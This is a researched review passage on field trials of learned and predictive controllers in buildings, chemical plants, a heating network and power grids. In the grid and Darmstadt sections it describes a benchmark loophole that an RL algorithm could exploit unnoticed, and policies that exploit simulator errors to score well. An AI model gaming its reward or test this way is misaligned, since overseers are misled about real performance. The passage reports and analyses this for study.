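The tests at both chiller plants compared RL with hand-written rules, so they don't show whether model predictive control (MPC) would have done as well. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested both RL and MPC in a detached 208 m² house in Indiana, built in the 1920s. The occupants lived there throughout the tests. An electric heat pump heats the house, with resistance heaters as backup.

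Each controller ran for about a month. Every hour it planned the next 24 hours and sent a temperature setpoint to the thermostat. Both used the same simple model of the house:

$$C\,\dot{T} = H + G - \frac{T - T_w}{R_w} - \frac{T - T_o}{R_o}$$

Here $T$ is the indoor air temperature and $\dot{T}$ is its rate of change. $T_w$ is the temperature of the walls and furnishings, and $T_o$ is the outdoor temperature. $C$ is the heat needed to warm the house by one degree, and the two $R$ terms are resistances to heat flow. $H$ is heat from the heating system, and $G$ is heat from sunshine, people and appliances.

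An engineer fitted the MPC model to past data and then left it unchanged. The RL method first learned its model and cost weights by imitating the old controller, then adjusted both every night. It also chose each action by solving an MPC-style optimisation, so the comparison is between a fixed predictive controller and one that keeps learning.

| | Constant setpoint | MPC | RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
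| Days analysed | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Period | Dec 2022 to Apr 2023 | Feb to Mar 2023 | Jan to Feb 2025 |
| Energy saved, adjusted for weather (95% interval) | – | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.3) |
| Energy saved, also adjusted for indoor temperature | – | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9) |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |
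| Estimated engineering for another house | – | 9 days | 6 days |

Reinforcement learning (RL) appeared to use less energy than model predictive control (MPC), but the difference was far too small to be statistically significant and arose because the house was colder under RL. After adjustment for indoor temperature, MPC used slightly less energy, though this difference was not significant either. The occupants reported discomfort three times under RL, once on the second day and twice in the middle of February. Practitioners usually accept a predicted dissatisfaction of up to 10%, a limit that MPC narrowly met and RL exceeded.

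The team estimated that RL needed less engineering than MPC, but RL left the house less comfortable without saving more energy. The set-up may partly explain the discomfort. MPC reset its discomfort penalty every 12 hours to keep predicted dissatisfaction below 10%, whereas RL used a fixed penalty that the team had chosen by hand. A higher penalty for RL would probably have kept the house warmer and reduced the savings.

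RL's three-day advantage in labour is also uncertain. The team estimated that a future installation would need about four days for sensors and connections with either method, plus five days of control work for MPC or two for RL. In the trial, RL reused the infrastructure built for MPC, and failures in external software or measurement interrupted RL five times. Each failure took half a day to two days to fix. MPC also needed about ten days of maintenance.

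Continued learning also introduced an error that fixed MPC cannot develop. The RL model's estimate of solar heating drifted below zero, which would mean that sunshine cooled the house. Communication faults can also corrupt the model. If the thermostat never receives a command but the log records it as carried out, the algorithm learns from an action that never happened. The team recommends reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using the data. A separate rule kept both controllers from setting the thermostat below 17 °C.

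Results from one house in different winters cannot show how RL compares with predictive control in general. Mulayim and colleagues cite a comparison in a commercial test building where the leading predictive controller saved over 50% of energy and RL saved 48%, so RL had no advantage there either. RL can also improve temperature control without saving energy. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a two-month trial by Silvestri and colleagues in which an RL policy controlled cooling through a building's concrete structure. It held indoor temperatures 68% closer to target than the best rule-based controller did, and used no more energy.

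### How many studies reach real buildings

*Reinforcement learning for building controls* (Wang and Hong, 2020) found that only 11% of the RL studies it reviewed had applied the method in a real building. This is the most often quoted figure, and Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues still rely on it. It is a share of research papers from six years ago, so it is weak evidence of how many buildings use RL today. Mulayim and colleagues could find only 43 days of earlier published RL trials in houses, spread over four studies.

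Reviews sometimes don't make clear whether a result comes from simulation or from a building in operation. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues report savings of 25 to 40% for RL "in digital twin settings", meaning simulation models linked to real buildings, but in the same sentence they say the savings occurred in real offices in Switzerland and Norway. A reader cannot tell whether the policies ever controlled the equipment.

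Real trials can mislead too when they cover only part of a building. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 80 papers on field trials in commercial buildings. Only 34 described trials that controlled a whole building, and none of the other 46 explicitly accounted for heat flowing in from neighbouring rooms when reporting savings. If a controller lets one office cool down, the rooms around it lose heat to that office and their heating uses more energy.

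Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, worked out the size of this error (HVAC stands for heating, ventilation and air conditioning). When energy prices change slowly, the overstatement relative to the true saving is

$$e = \frac{\alpha_{12}}{\alpha_{10}}$$

where $\alpha_{12}$ measures how easily heat passes between the controlled room and its neighbours, and $\alpha_{10}$ how easily it passes outdoors. For a room with no outside walls, $\alpha_{10}$ is zero and the whole reported saving is an illusion. In their simulated two-zone building, the controlled zone's heating bill fell by $1.83 over five days, an 18% saving. The other zone's bill rose by $1.21. The building as a whole saved $0.62, or 1.5%.

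Equipment performance drifts over months to years, and few trials last long enough to show whether savings persist. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite a survey in which seven studies, 14% of the total, reported more than a year of continuous operation in a real building, and none exceeded two years.

### Moving from one building to the next

Wang and Hong name three barriers to adoption: training takes too much time and data, the controllers are not robust enough, and they do not transfer well to other buildings. All three problems appeared in the trials, but whether a supplier can make money depends on transfer. Luo and colleagues used the same core algorithm at both sites, and a checklist from the first made cleaning the data faster at the second. Each new site still needs its own list of sensors, actions and limits. A policy trained on three chillers cannot be applied directly to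 a plant with two, and a penalty that balances comfort and energy in one building may not do so in another. Researchers hope to reduce this work through transfer learning, which starts each new policy from one trained elsewhere.

The cost of labour matters more in small buildings. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that one day of an engineer's time in the United States can cost over $1,000, as much as either controller would save a typical house in several years. Even with six days of work instead of nine, the labour cost could take many years to recover. A large chiller plant is a better prospect because the same work can reduce a much larger bill. *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?* (2024), which draws on a workshop with companies and government, urges researchers to concentrate on demonstrating the business case.

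In February 2026, Khabbazi and Kircher wrote that advanced HVAC control, in which they include both MPC and RL, was still not widely used. Commercial building controls already include some learning, but not necessarily RL. Optimum-start programs, for example, switch on the heating as late as possible while still warming the building before people arrive. They compare the predicted warm-up time with the actual one and correct the next prediction. This is adaptive control, with no policy trained to maximise a reward. A product that its supplier calls "self-learning" or "AI-powered" therefore may not use RL, and may only advise an operator.

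## Chemical, gas and factory plants

Chemical plant owners have been slower to let a learned policy move their valves, since a mistake can spoil the product or release something flammable, which is more serious than an uncomfortable office. The best-documented case is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, which purifies butadiene, the starting material for synthetic rubber. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022 and now belongs to ENEOS Materials, part of the energy group ENEOS. Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, supplied the policy and most of the published information about it.

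### A column that operators ran by hand

A distillation column separates liquids that boil at different temperatures. Heat at the bottom turns part of the mixture into vapour, which rises, and the substance with the lower boiling point collects at the top. Separation is difficult in the Yokkaichi column because the boiling points are close together. Swings in the liquid level can also reduce purity. The column runs partly on waste heat from other processes, which is cheap but varies, and partly on steam, which takes fuel to make. Rain and snow also disturb it by suddenly cooling the surrounding air.

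Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the level steady and the butadiene pure while using as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Yokogawa sponsored the article, which covers a 2026 Yokogawa conference.

PID loops and MPC already controlled much of the plant. The operators told Yokogawa, in *"A world's first" is now routine*, that they had also tried to automate these two valves. They had tried both the plant's distributed control system (DCS), the usual form of basic process control system in a large plant, and advanced process control (APC), which uses a predictive model to send setpoints to PID loops, but neither worked. The companies give no details of those attempts, so it is hard to judge whether a better predictive controller would have succeeded.

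ENEOS Materials looked for a process that still needed frequent attention from operators. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the company, told the conference that it did not want to replace PID or APC where they already worked well. This is a sensible way to choose a first project, but it also meant that the policy was compared with a weak baseline.

### How FKDPP learns

Yokogawa's algorithm is called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). The company developed it in 2018 with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, starting from a method that the institute had used to train robots.

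*Dynamic policy programming* keeps learning stable when there are few trials to learn from. A simple RL algorithm can change its policy drastically after a few lucky results. Dynamic policy programming instead maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the previous policy:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left( r_{t+1} - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\ln\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\bar{\pi}(a_t \mid s_t)} \right)\right]$$

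Here $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the new policy chooses action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\bar{\pi}$ is the same probability under the previous policy. A smaller $\eta$ means a larger penalty for changing the policy, so each update is small and a few misleading trials cannot change the policy much.

The *kernel* is a formula that measures how similar two plant states are. The algorithm uses it to apply what it learned at one combination of temperatures and flows to similar combinations it has not tried. Most current RL uses a neural network to generalize in this way instead.

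*Factorial* means the algorithm splits up the choice of action. Four valves with five moves each have $5^4 = 625$ combinations, but a policy that handles each valve separately has only $4 \times 5 = 20$ moves to evaluate. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020), which covers a later version of the algorithm, presents this combination as a way to reduce the very large number of samples that RL otherwise needs in a chemical plant.

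Kanokogi, one of FKDPP's inventors, reports that the algorithm needed only about 30 trials to learn on a simulated vinyl acetate plant with nine sensors and four valves. He contrasts this with the millions or billions of cycles that RL can take to learn a task. These figures may not be comparable, because one trial can contain many control decisions. Even when learning is fast, a typical deployment takes one to two years, Yokogawa's Karthik Gopalakrishnan said in the Chemical Processing interview *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), because the policy has to be safe, tested and validated before it controls a plant.

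The reward matters at least as much as the algorithm. Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor who co-developed FKDPP, called reward design the key to reinforcement learning and attributed the Yokkaichi policy's stability to the process knowledge built into the reward. Yokogawa's announcements don't include the formula, but Gopalakrishnan said the policy loses reward as it approaches or crosses set boundaries. This penalty discourages bad actions during training but cannot rule them out in service, so the plant still needs hard limits outside the policy.

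### From the simulator to the valves

The project began in August 2020. Engineers built a simulation of the plant and trained FKDPP in it. They then ran the policy on past operating data to check whether it was stable and how it would have responded to problems. Next, they gave it live data and asked experienced operators whether they agreed with its instructions. If the team could not explain the policy's behaviour, or could not see a clear energy benefit, they trained it further.

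For six months the policy only proposed valve positions, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. At about this stage, the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes described it as a reference system, with people deciding whether to use its values (*Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples*, 2021). Japan's economy ministry subsidised the project, and the two managers who started it, one from each company, had served together on the committee that wrote the ministry's guidelines for assessing AI in plant safety.

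In January 2022 the team connected the policy to the valves. The policy sends valve positions, not setpoints, so its commands bypass the PID loops. They still pass through the plant's DCS, Yokogawa's CENTUM VP, and rule-based limits constrain them. Sakura said the AI model "was never the only safety barrier". The existing alarms, interlocks (which block an action unless certain conditions hold) and emergency shutdown devices stayed in place.

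An operator can stop the policy at any time and return to normal DCS operation. For these two valves, that means adjusting them by hand, because they were not automated before. The fallback therefore depends on the operators' skill, and operators who no longer adjust the valves every 15 minutes may lose some of it.

### Thirty-five days, then a year

The companies had agreed to count the test as a success if the policy ran the column for at least 30 days before a scheduled maintenance shutdown, Yokogawa's vice president Kenji Hasegawa explains in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*. The policy ran it for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and stopped only for the maintenance. Sakura said that no operator took over and that the column made no off-specification product.

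Despite that record, staff called one manager several times to ask whether they could switch the policy off, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They left it running. The policy is meant to keep the level within 5% of its target, and plant staff hope to narrow that to 2%.

The 840-hour test is good evidence that the policy could handle ordinary winter operation, but it was far too short to reveal much about rare, dangerous faults. After the shutdown, the policy ran through the following seasons, with outdoor temperatures varying by about 40 °C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it on 30 March 2023, after almost a year.

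Yokogawa's accounts disagree about which policy ran during that year. In its announcement of the adoption, Yokogawa (2023) says that the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. According to the company's later case study, a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after that shutdown. If the case study is right, the 35 days and the following year tested two different policies, so their operating hours can't be added together as evidence for one controller.

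### What the 40% covers

Yokogawa reported that the policy cut steam use and the associated carbon dioxide by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote, this covers only the steam that the plant had used to maintain the liquid level. If that were a quarter of the column's steam, total use would fall by 10%, but the company doesn't give the share or the number of tonnes. Its later case study and Control Global's article report a 40% cut in steam use without the footnote.

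The 40% figure compares the policy with manual operation. An operator who returns to a valve every 15 minutes has good reason to use more steam than necessary, because steam is more dependable than waste heat and a margin protects the product. Any automatic controller that could hold the level continuously would save some of that extra steam. The 40% is therefore the benefit of automating the task with this policy, and nobody has measured how much of it a conventional controller could have achieved. Gopalakrishnan said that the customer had calculated and approved the savings, which is some reassurance about the arithmetic.

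The motive was partly to save fuel and partly to cope with the loss of experienced operators, who are retiring from Japan's petrochemical plants faster than companies can replace them. A controller that needs no operator input day or night would be useful to ENEOS Materials even if it saved no steam.

### From one column to a standard product

By 2026 the policy had run in routine production for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, and Sakura attributed no problems to the model. Plant staff have been working on a better version and say they can return to the current one if the new one fails. This suggests that they install each policy as a fixed version and do not let it keep changing in service.

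In November 2026 Yokogawa began selling a new release of its CENTUM control system with AI functions as standard, as it announced in *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an article written by AI agents, an FKDPP policy can now run inside the same field controller that runs the PID loops, and operators watch it from the same screens. Previously, the policy usually ran in a small program on another computer that exchanged data with the DCS. Running it in the controller removes one communication link that can fail. The controller still needs a model that FKDPP has produced, so a policy must still be trained and checked.

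### Several policies at a Saudi gas plant

Raw natural gas often contains hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide. An acid gas removal unit washes them out with an amine solution, then heats the solution with steam to drive off the gases so the amine can be reused. Circulating more amine cleans the gas more thoroughly but takes more steam and pumping. Operators who are unsure of the right amount usually circulate too much.

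At Aramco's Fadhili plant, several FKDPP policies control this process directly. Aramco and Yokogawa introduced them section by section, in three phases, until they covered the core of the unit. As at Yokkaichi, the policies learned on a simulator, engineers assessed them, and the plant's existing control system supplied the safety functions. Yokogawa (2025) reported initial reductions of 10 to 15% in amine and steam use and around 5% in power use, along with much less manual intervention.

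The company published those numbers in October 2025, while a detailed evaluation was still under way. It did not state the baseline or the measurement period, so the numbers are weaker evidence than the Yokkaichi figure, which was reported with its comparison.

Using several policies at once is more novel. When one policy changes the flow of amine, it disturbs the section that another controls, and two policies that are each stable alone can keep reacting to each other's corrections. Yokogawa called the policies "coordinated" in its announcement, while Gopalakrishnan, describing the same project a few weeks later, spoke of agents "working independently". Neither explained what information the policies share. Introducing the policies in phases would have let engineers spot bad interactions between sections, provided those interactions occurred under the operating conditions of those months.

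### A refinery that uses a different kind of learning

Another ENEOS company, ENEOS Corporation, runs a separate butadiene unit under AI control at its refinery in Kawasaki. Preferred Networks, the Tokyo AI company that supplied the system, reports in *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023) that the system has run continuously since January 2023, after a two-day trial in 2021. It reads 363 sensors, tracks 13 operating factors and moves nine valves at once.

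A larger system followed in January 2024 on the refinery's atmospheric distillation unit, which does the first separation of crude oil into products. It monitors 24 factors, using up to 930 sensors, and adjusts 13 valves. Control is hardest when the refinery switches from one crude oil to another, because the new oil contains different proportions of light and heavy components. ENEOS (2024) described better stability and efficiency than under manual operation, but the only data it gave were sample graphs. Both systems are now in regular use, according to the company's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

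These controllers act on real equipment, but they probably don't use reinforcement learning. The Liaison Council's 2021 summary classifies the ENEOS and Preferred Networks system as supervised regression. The system learned from past process data to predict future flows and product properties, and the controller looked for settings with good predicted results. This is closer to MPC with a learned model, like the one Google tested on its server floor, than to reinforcement learning. The classification predates both permanent installations, and the companies' later announcements refer only to "AI", so the method may have changed.

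The same summary lists a requirement that would be useful for any learned controller. The system had to indicate when plant conditions were outside the range covered by its training, and the developers had to limit how often it wrongly reported that they were inside it. That warning lets an operator take over before the policy makes a visible mistake. But the warning is itself a learned judgement, and its errors matter most in conditions nobody has seen before.

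### Learning on the real equipment

Yokogawa also tried FKDPP at its own sensor factory in Komagane, where clean rooms need tightly controlled temperature and humidity. Heating, cooling and ventilation use 30% of the factory's energy. On a quiet day during a planned production stop in early 2020, the team began training the policy on the real equipment, without first using a simulator. Kanokogi reports that after about 20 rounds it could run the system well enough for production, and that it kept adjusting over the following months.

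The factory could tolerate this because no product was at risk that day and the large rooms change temperature slowly, but neither condition would hold for long in a distillation column.

The factory saved 3.6% of its liquefied petroleum gas. This is far less than 40%, but engineers at Komagane had spent years improving the old control scheme and by 2019 had reached what Kanokogi calls its practical limits. Although the processes are too different to compare directly, 3.6% is probably a better guide than 40% to what a well-tuned automatic plant could gain.

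### A heating network where the simulated savings disappeared

Lademann and colleagues tested a learned policy on real equipment in the Darmstadt heating network, against the rules that normally run the network. Their study provides the most detailed published comparison between a simulated result and a real one.

The simulations covered 90 days and the real tests three days for each controller.

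| | Rules, simulated | RL, simulated | Rules, real | RL, real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Running time measure for wear (hours, longer is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

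RL cut operating cost by 18% in simulation. On the real network, it cost about 4% more than rule-based control and left the supply considerably too cold. Only emissions were still slightly better. The policy ran stably throughout with no safety problems, so it would have passed a test of only whether it could control the plant.

The learned policy kept the storage tank in constant use, switching frequently between charging and discharging, and never started the second of the two combined heat and power units. Using the tank this way steadied temperatures but did not shift electricity production to the hours when power was expensive, which was the main reason for having a tank.

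Lademann and colleagues give three reasons for this. The policy received current energy prices but no forecasts of prices or demand, so it could not plan for an expensive evening. The reward may have given too little weight to savings that arrive hours after the decision that produces them, and the discount factor reduced their weight further.

All three convincingly explain the routine, but they don't explain why the policy performed worse than the rules on the real network. In simulation, it followed the same routine and outperformed them. Something about the real network must have made the routine more expensive or less effective than the model predicted, and Lademann and colleagues point to the model. During calibration, several fitted parameters ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, which usually means that the fit is compensating for a faulty measurement or for something the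 model leaves out.

Training makes such errors worse, because an RL algorithm searches for the actions that score best in the model, including those that score well only because the model is wrong about them. Hand-written rules don't come from such a search, so their performance drops less on the real plant. A calibration check on two days of ordinary operation can miss the problem entirely, because the trained policy will operate the plant differently.

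Three days is a short test, and the tanks held different amounts of heat at the start of each run, which makes the first day easier for a controller that starts with a warm tank. The researchers used measures that reduce this effect, but a cost difference of 0.3 cents could still be chance. The threefold difference in temperature shortfall is less likely to be. They also tested model predictive control and a market-based controller on the same network, and Lademann, Clement and colleagues (2026) released the data for all three controllers in *Supplementary Material*.

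### Why Yokkaichi worked and Darmstadt did not

The Yokkaichi policy also learned in a simulator, so the gap between simulation and reality does not by itself make a policy fail. One difference between Yokkaichi and Darmstadt is how soon the results of an action appear. A liquid level responds soon after each valve movement, so the policy can correct any drift caused by a slightly inaccurate model. At Darmstadt, the benefit of storing heat might not appear until the next day. The policy can still detect from measurements that the water is too cold, but it cannot learn from the next few readings that it ran an engine at the wrong hour.

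For six months, operators at Yokkaichi also compared the policy's proposals with what they would have done, and the team could retrain the policy whenever the two differed for no good reason. An operator at Darmstadt would probably have questioned a plan that left one engine permanently off.

The Darmstadt policy was compared with automatic rules that experts had designed for that network, whereas the Yokkaichi policy was compared with manual adjustment.

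University researchers published the Darmstadt figures, including the unfavourable ones, in a paper about the difficulties of RL. The results from Yokkaichi, Fadhili, Kawasaki and Komagane all come from companies that sell or use the controllers. Those companies have little reason to announce a trial in which a learned policy performed worse than a PID loop, so their reported successes cannot show how often such projects succeed.

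## Electricity grids

When the learned policy at Darmstadt performed badly, a heating network ran too cold. A mistake on an electricity grid can affect more, because the grid connects thousands of power stations, substations and customers, and a wrong action in one place changes the flow of power in many others at once. Almost all research on RL for grids has therefore stayed in simulators.

Transmission grids carry power over long distances at high voltage, and distribution grids deliver it to customers at lower voltages. A mistake on a transmission grid can black out a region, while one on a distribution grid usually affects one district.

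### Four jobs for a learned policy

| Task | What the policy would choose | Time available | Cost of a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rerouting power | Which lines connect to each other inside a substation | Usually minutes, less in a severe overload | Lines trip one after another, at worst causing a blackout |
| Holding voltage | Setpoints for generators, capacitors and transformers | Minutes for routine corrections | Damaged equipment or a voltage collapse |
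| Shedding load in an emergency | Which customers to disconnect | Seconds or less | Needless power cuts, or a wider blackout if it sheds too little |
| Scheduling batteries | When to charge and discharge | Minutes to hours | Usually money and battery wear, but also an empty battery in a shortage |

Rerouting has attracted the most attention. Power spreads over every available path, so when a line $e$ drops out, its flow moves to the others. Engineers estimate the new flow on a line $\ell$ with

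$$f_\ell' = f_\ell + L_{\ell,e}\, f_e$$

where $f_\ell$ and $f_e$ are the flows before the loss and $L_{\ell,e}$ is the share of the lost flow that line $\ell$ picks up. Suppose a line with a limit of 100 MW carries 80 MW, and a neighbour carrying 100 MW trips. If $L_{\ell,e}$ is 0.3, the first line now carries 110 MW and may trip too.

Operators usually relieve an overload by redispatch, which means paying some power stations to produce more and others less. They can also reroute the power. Inside a substation, lines and generators connect to metal bars called busbars. Moving some of the lines to a second, separate busbar splits the substation in two and changes the routes the power takes. Han, Xu and Hill (2026) point out in *Power Grid Topology Control* that this needs only circuit breakers that grids already have, many of which can switch tens of thousands of times.

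Choosing how to configure substations is hard because there are so many options. A substation with $d$ connections has $2^{d-1}$ ways to divide them between two busbars. Ten connections give 512 arrangements, and two such substations give 262,144 combinations. A trained neural network can output a candidate in milliseconds, which is the main argument for using RL for this task.

Load shedding is the only one of the four tasks for which an advisory tool would be useless, because operators have no time to read and approve a recommendation. After a short circuit, voltage can stay so low that the grid collapses unless part of the demand is disconnected within seconds. A load-shedding policy therefore has to act without an operator's approval, in conditions it has almost certainly never encountered on the real grid.

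### Learning to Run a Power Network

Most published results come from the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions, which use Grid2Op, a simulator from the French transmission operator RTE. A 2026 edition is part of AI4RealNet, a European research project whose partners include RTE and TenneT, the transmission operator for the Netherlands and part of Germany.

*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 version. The simulated grid has 118 nodes, 186 lines and 62 generators, and each scenario lasts one week in five-minute steps. At each step the controller can rearrange a substation, connect or disconnect a line, redispatch generators, cut renewable output or use storage. It may change at most one substation and one line per region per step, and cannot change them again for three steps.

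The simulator trips a line that stays overloaded for more than three steps, and trips it immediately at twice its limit. A simulated opponent also disconnects lines without warning. It chooses from 22 lines in three regions, and attacks in each region come roughly 32 hours apart. The scenario ends early if the grid collapses. The score is

$$0.8\,C_{\text{op}} + 0.2\,C_{\text{lc}}$$

where $C_{\text{op}}$ measures operating cost, including the cost of a blackout, and $C_{\text{lc}}$ measures how much of the available renewable energy the grid used. Both run from −100 to 100. Doing nothing earns a $C_{\text{op}}$ of 0.

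*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) reviews the leading competition entries from 2019 to 2023. The 2019 winner combined a neural network that estimates the value of each action with imitation of good examples. In 2020, one leading entry used an actor-critic method, which trains a policy alongside a neural network that evaluates it, and another used evolutionary search. The 2022 winner adapted AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The 2023 winners used versions of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RL algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

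In almost all of these agents, the neural network is only part of the controller. The agents usually do nothing until a line approaches its limit, then simulate the most promising actions from a shortened list before choosing one. An agent adapted from a 2023 winner adds hand-written safety rules and a conventional optimiser. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) uses a version of it as a baseline and describes it as a highly specialised engineering solution, tailored to one grid's set of actions. Expert systems without RL have also finished in the top three several times.

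Most of this work gives one agent control of the whole grid, but several operators or control centres usually share control of a real grid. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a benchmark, also simulated, in which several agents each control part of the network.

### Search against learning

Zetto and colleagues compared several methods on a small grid with 14 substations, where a full run lasts 8,064 steps, or four weeks.

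| Agent | Average steps before failure | Share of full run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 847 | 10.5% |
| PPO, switching only | 3,250 | 40.3% |
| PPO with staged training | 4,130 | 51.2% |
| PPO with tuned rewards and hand-written rules | 7,403 | 91.8% |
| AlphaZero-style search | 7,486 | 92.8% |
| The same search with a simpler reward | 7,937 | 98.4% |

Hand-written rules and tuning mattered far more than the choice between PPO and search. A reward of 1 for every step on which the grid still works and 0 when it fails beat rewards that also scored line loads or energy losses. This may be because the more complex rewards penalised moves that looked bad for a few steps but saved the grid later.

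AlphaZero is itself an RL method, so the table doesn't show that search beats RL. In a more direct test, the search kept the grid running for 7,220 steps on average with no learned guidance, and 7,250 with a learned policy to guide it and a hand-written rule to judge positions. Zetto and colleagues conclude that pure RL is not enough, and suggest that the ability to run a grid may come more from search and physics than from the learned policy. The evidence is good for this small grid, but the figures are peaks during training, and the search needed about 40 million training steps, compared with roughly 100,000 for the best PPO agent.

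Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered the AI4RealNet challenge with a controller that has no learned policy. It proposes actions using the line-loss formula above and an optimiser, simulates each one ten minutes ahead, and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. It completed 189 of 208 scenarios in the final test and ranked among the top five entries during validation. It made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds, so a trained network's speed gave RL little advantage on this task.

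The team had tried using learning in three places in earlier versions. A network that proposed extra actions brought no detectable gain, and the best network for ranking actions only matched the hand-designed ranking. A policy that chose actions directly performed worse after training than before. These were one team's attempts, and the team warns against generalizing the result to all learned control.

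Part of the controller's success comes from a loophole. In this benchmark, an attack on a region fails if any of the region's attackable lines is already out of service. The team therefore kept one line per region disconnected whenever the grid was lightly loaded. In tests on 764 practice scenarios, this cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed scenarios from 679 to 706. On a real grid, disconnecting lines this way would waste spare capacity without protecting the other lines from storms. The same rule distorts the baselines. A controller that only reconnected lines completed 92 scenarios, fewer than the 152 completed by doing nothing, because each reconnection exposed the region to another attack.

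Krame Kadurha and colleagues disclose the loophole and show that the controller performs well without it. An RL algorithm could find the same loophole, and its use might go unnoticed among thousands of ordinary switching actions.

The entry also had two smaller faults. On the challenge platform, the code kept using flow estimates for the grid's original layout after the layout had changed, which it had not done on the team's own computers. And when renewable output was high and lines were lightly loaded, the controller sent batteries a request equal to their charging limit, but with the sign the simulator treats as discharging. The sign looks like a mistake, and the controller's own check would not catch it because it tests only whether any line will be overloaded. Both faults arose in moving between pieces of software, before any real equipment was involved.

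### What has reached a real grid

The most cited project is in the Chinese province of Jiangsu. State Grid's subsidiary there installed an RL program in its control centre in November 2019 (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020, *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*). Every five minutes, the program read the state of the grid around the city of Zhangjiagang, which has 45 substations and 12 generators, and calculated voltage setpoints for the generators. The goals were to keep voltages between 0.97 and 1.07 times their nominal value, keep lines within their limits and reduce energy losses.

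Over six weeks, the program produced valid settings for 99.41% of 7,249 recorded grid states. Voltages were outside their limits in 1,019 of these states. The program's settings fully corrected the voltages in 1,014 of them and improved those in the other five. Losses fell by 3.6% on average. Diao and colleagues describe the evidence as numerical simulations in a real-time operational environment. The data were live, but the results of the actions came from a power-flow program rather than the grid.

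The remaining 0.59% amounts to about 43 grid states, or one a day. The separate test of the trained policy is also weaker than it looks. The team seems to have added two more copies of the data, shuffled everything and kept 20% for testing. If so, about 96% of the test cases had a copy in the training set.

The reward deserves a look as well:

$$r = \begin{cases} -O/10 - V/100 & \text{if any limit is broken} \\ 50 - 1000\,\Delta P & \text{if losses fall} \\ -100 & \text{if losses rise by 2\% or more} \\ -1 - 50\,\Delta P & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

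Here $O$ measures line overloads, $V$ measures voltage violations and $\Delta P$ is the change in losses. A voltage of 1.08 at one point adds about 0.00001 to the penalty. If correcting it raises losses by 2%, the score falls by 100 points. As printed, the formula therefore gives a higher score for leaving the violation alone in that case. The program corrected nearly all violations anyway, probably because better voltages and lower losses usually went together. A grid where they conflict would be a harder test.

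Diao and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a closed-loop pilot was under way in a small zone, with the policy switching capacitors and reactors, but they gave no results from it. Di Shi, who had worked on the Jiangsu program, later led a study with ISO New England, which operates the transmission grid in six US states. In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) still called practical deployment "nascent".

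Despite its title, that study tested policies only in simulation, on problems that concern grid operators. Policies trained on models of two smaller test grids, with errors of up to 20% in the electrical properties of every line, still corrected voltages on the accurate models, though energy losses were sometimes higher. On a model of the real New England grid, a policy trained on 20 combinations of line failures corrected voltages in a single step for ten combinations it had not seen. When the reward did not penalize equipment movements, a policy on the 200-node test grid moved all 17 adjustable transformers in 2,605 of 10,000 cases, which would wear them out. Adding a bonus for leaving equipment alone reduced these movements.

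The clearest report of closed-loop control is Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026), which describes an RL agent on a distribution grid in Xinchang County, in eastern China. On 12 June 2026, solar output rose so high that power began to flow backwards through the local network. The agent ordered hydropower units to stop and changed how two 35 kV lines and three 10 kV lines operated, which ended the reverse flow. The report does not specify whether a person approved these actions.

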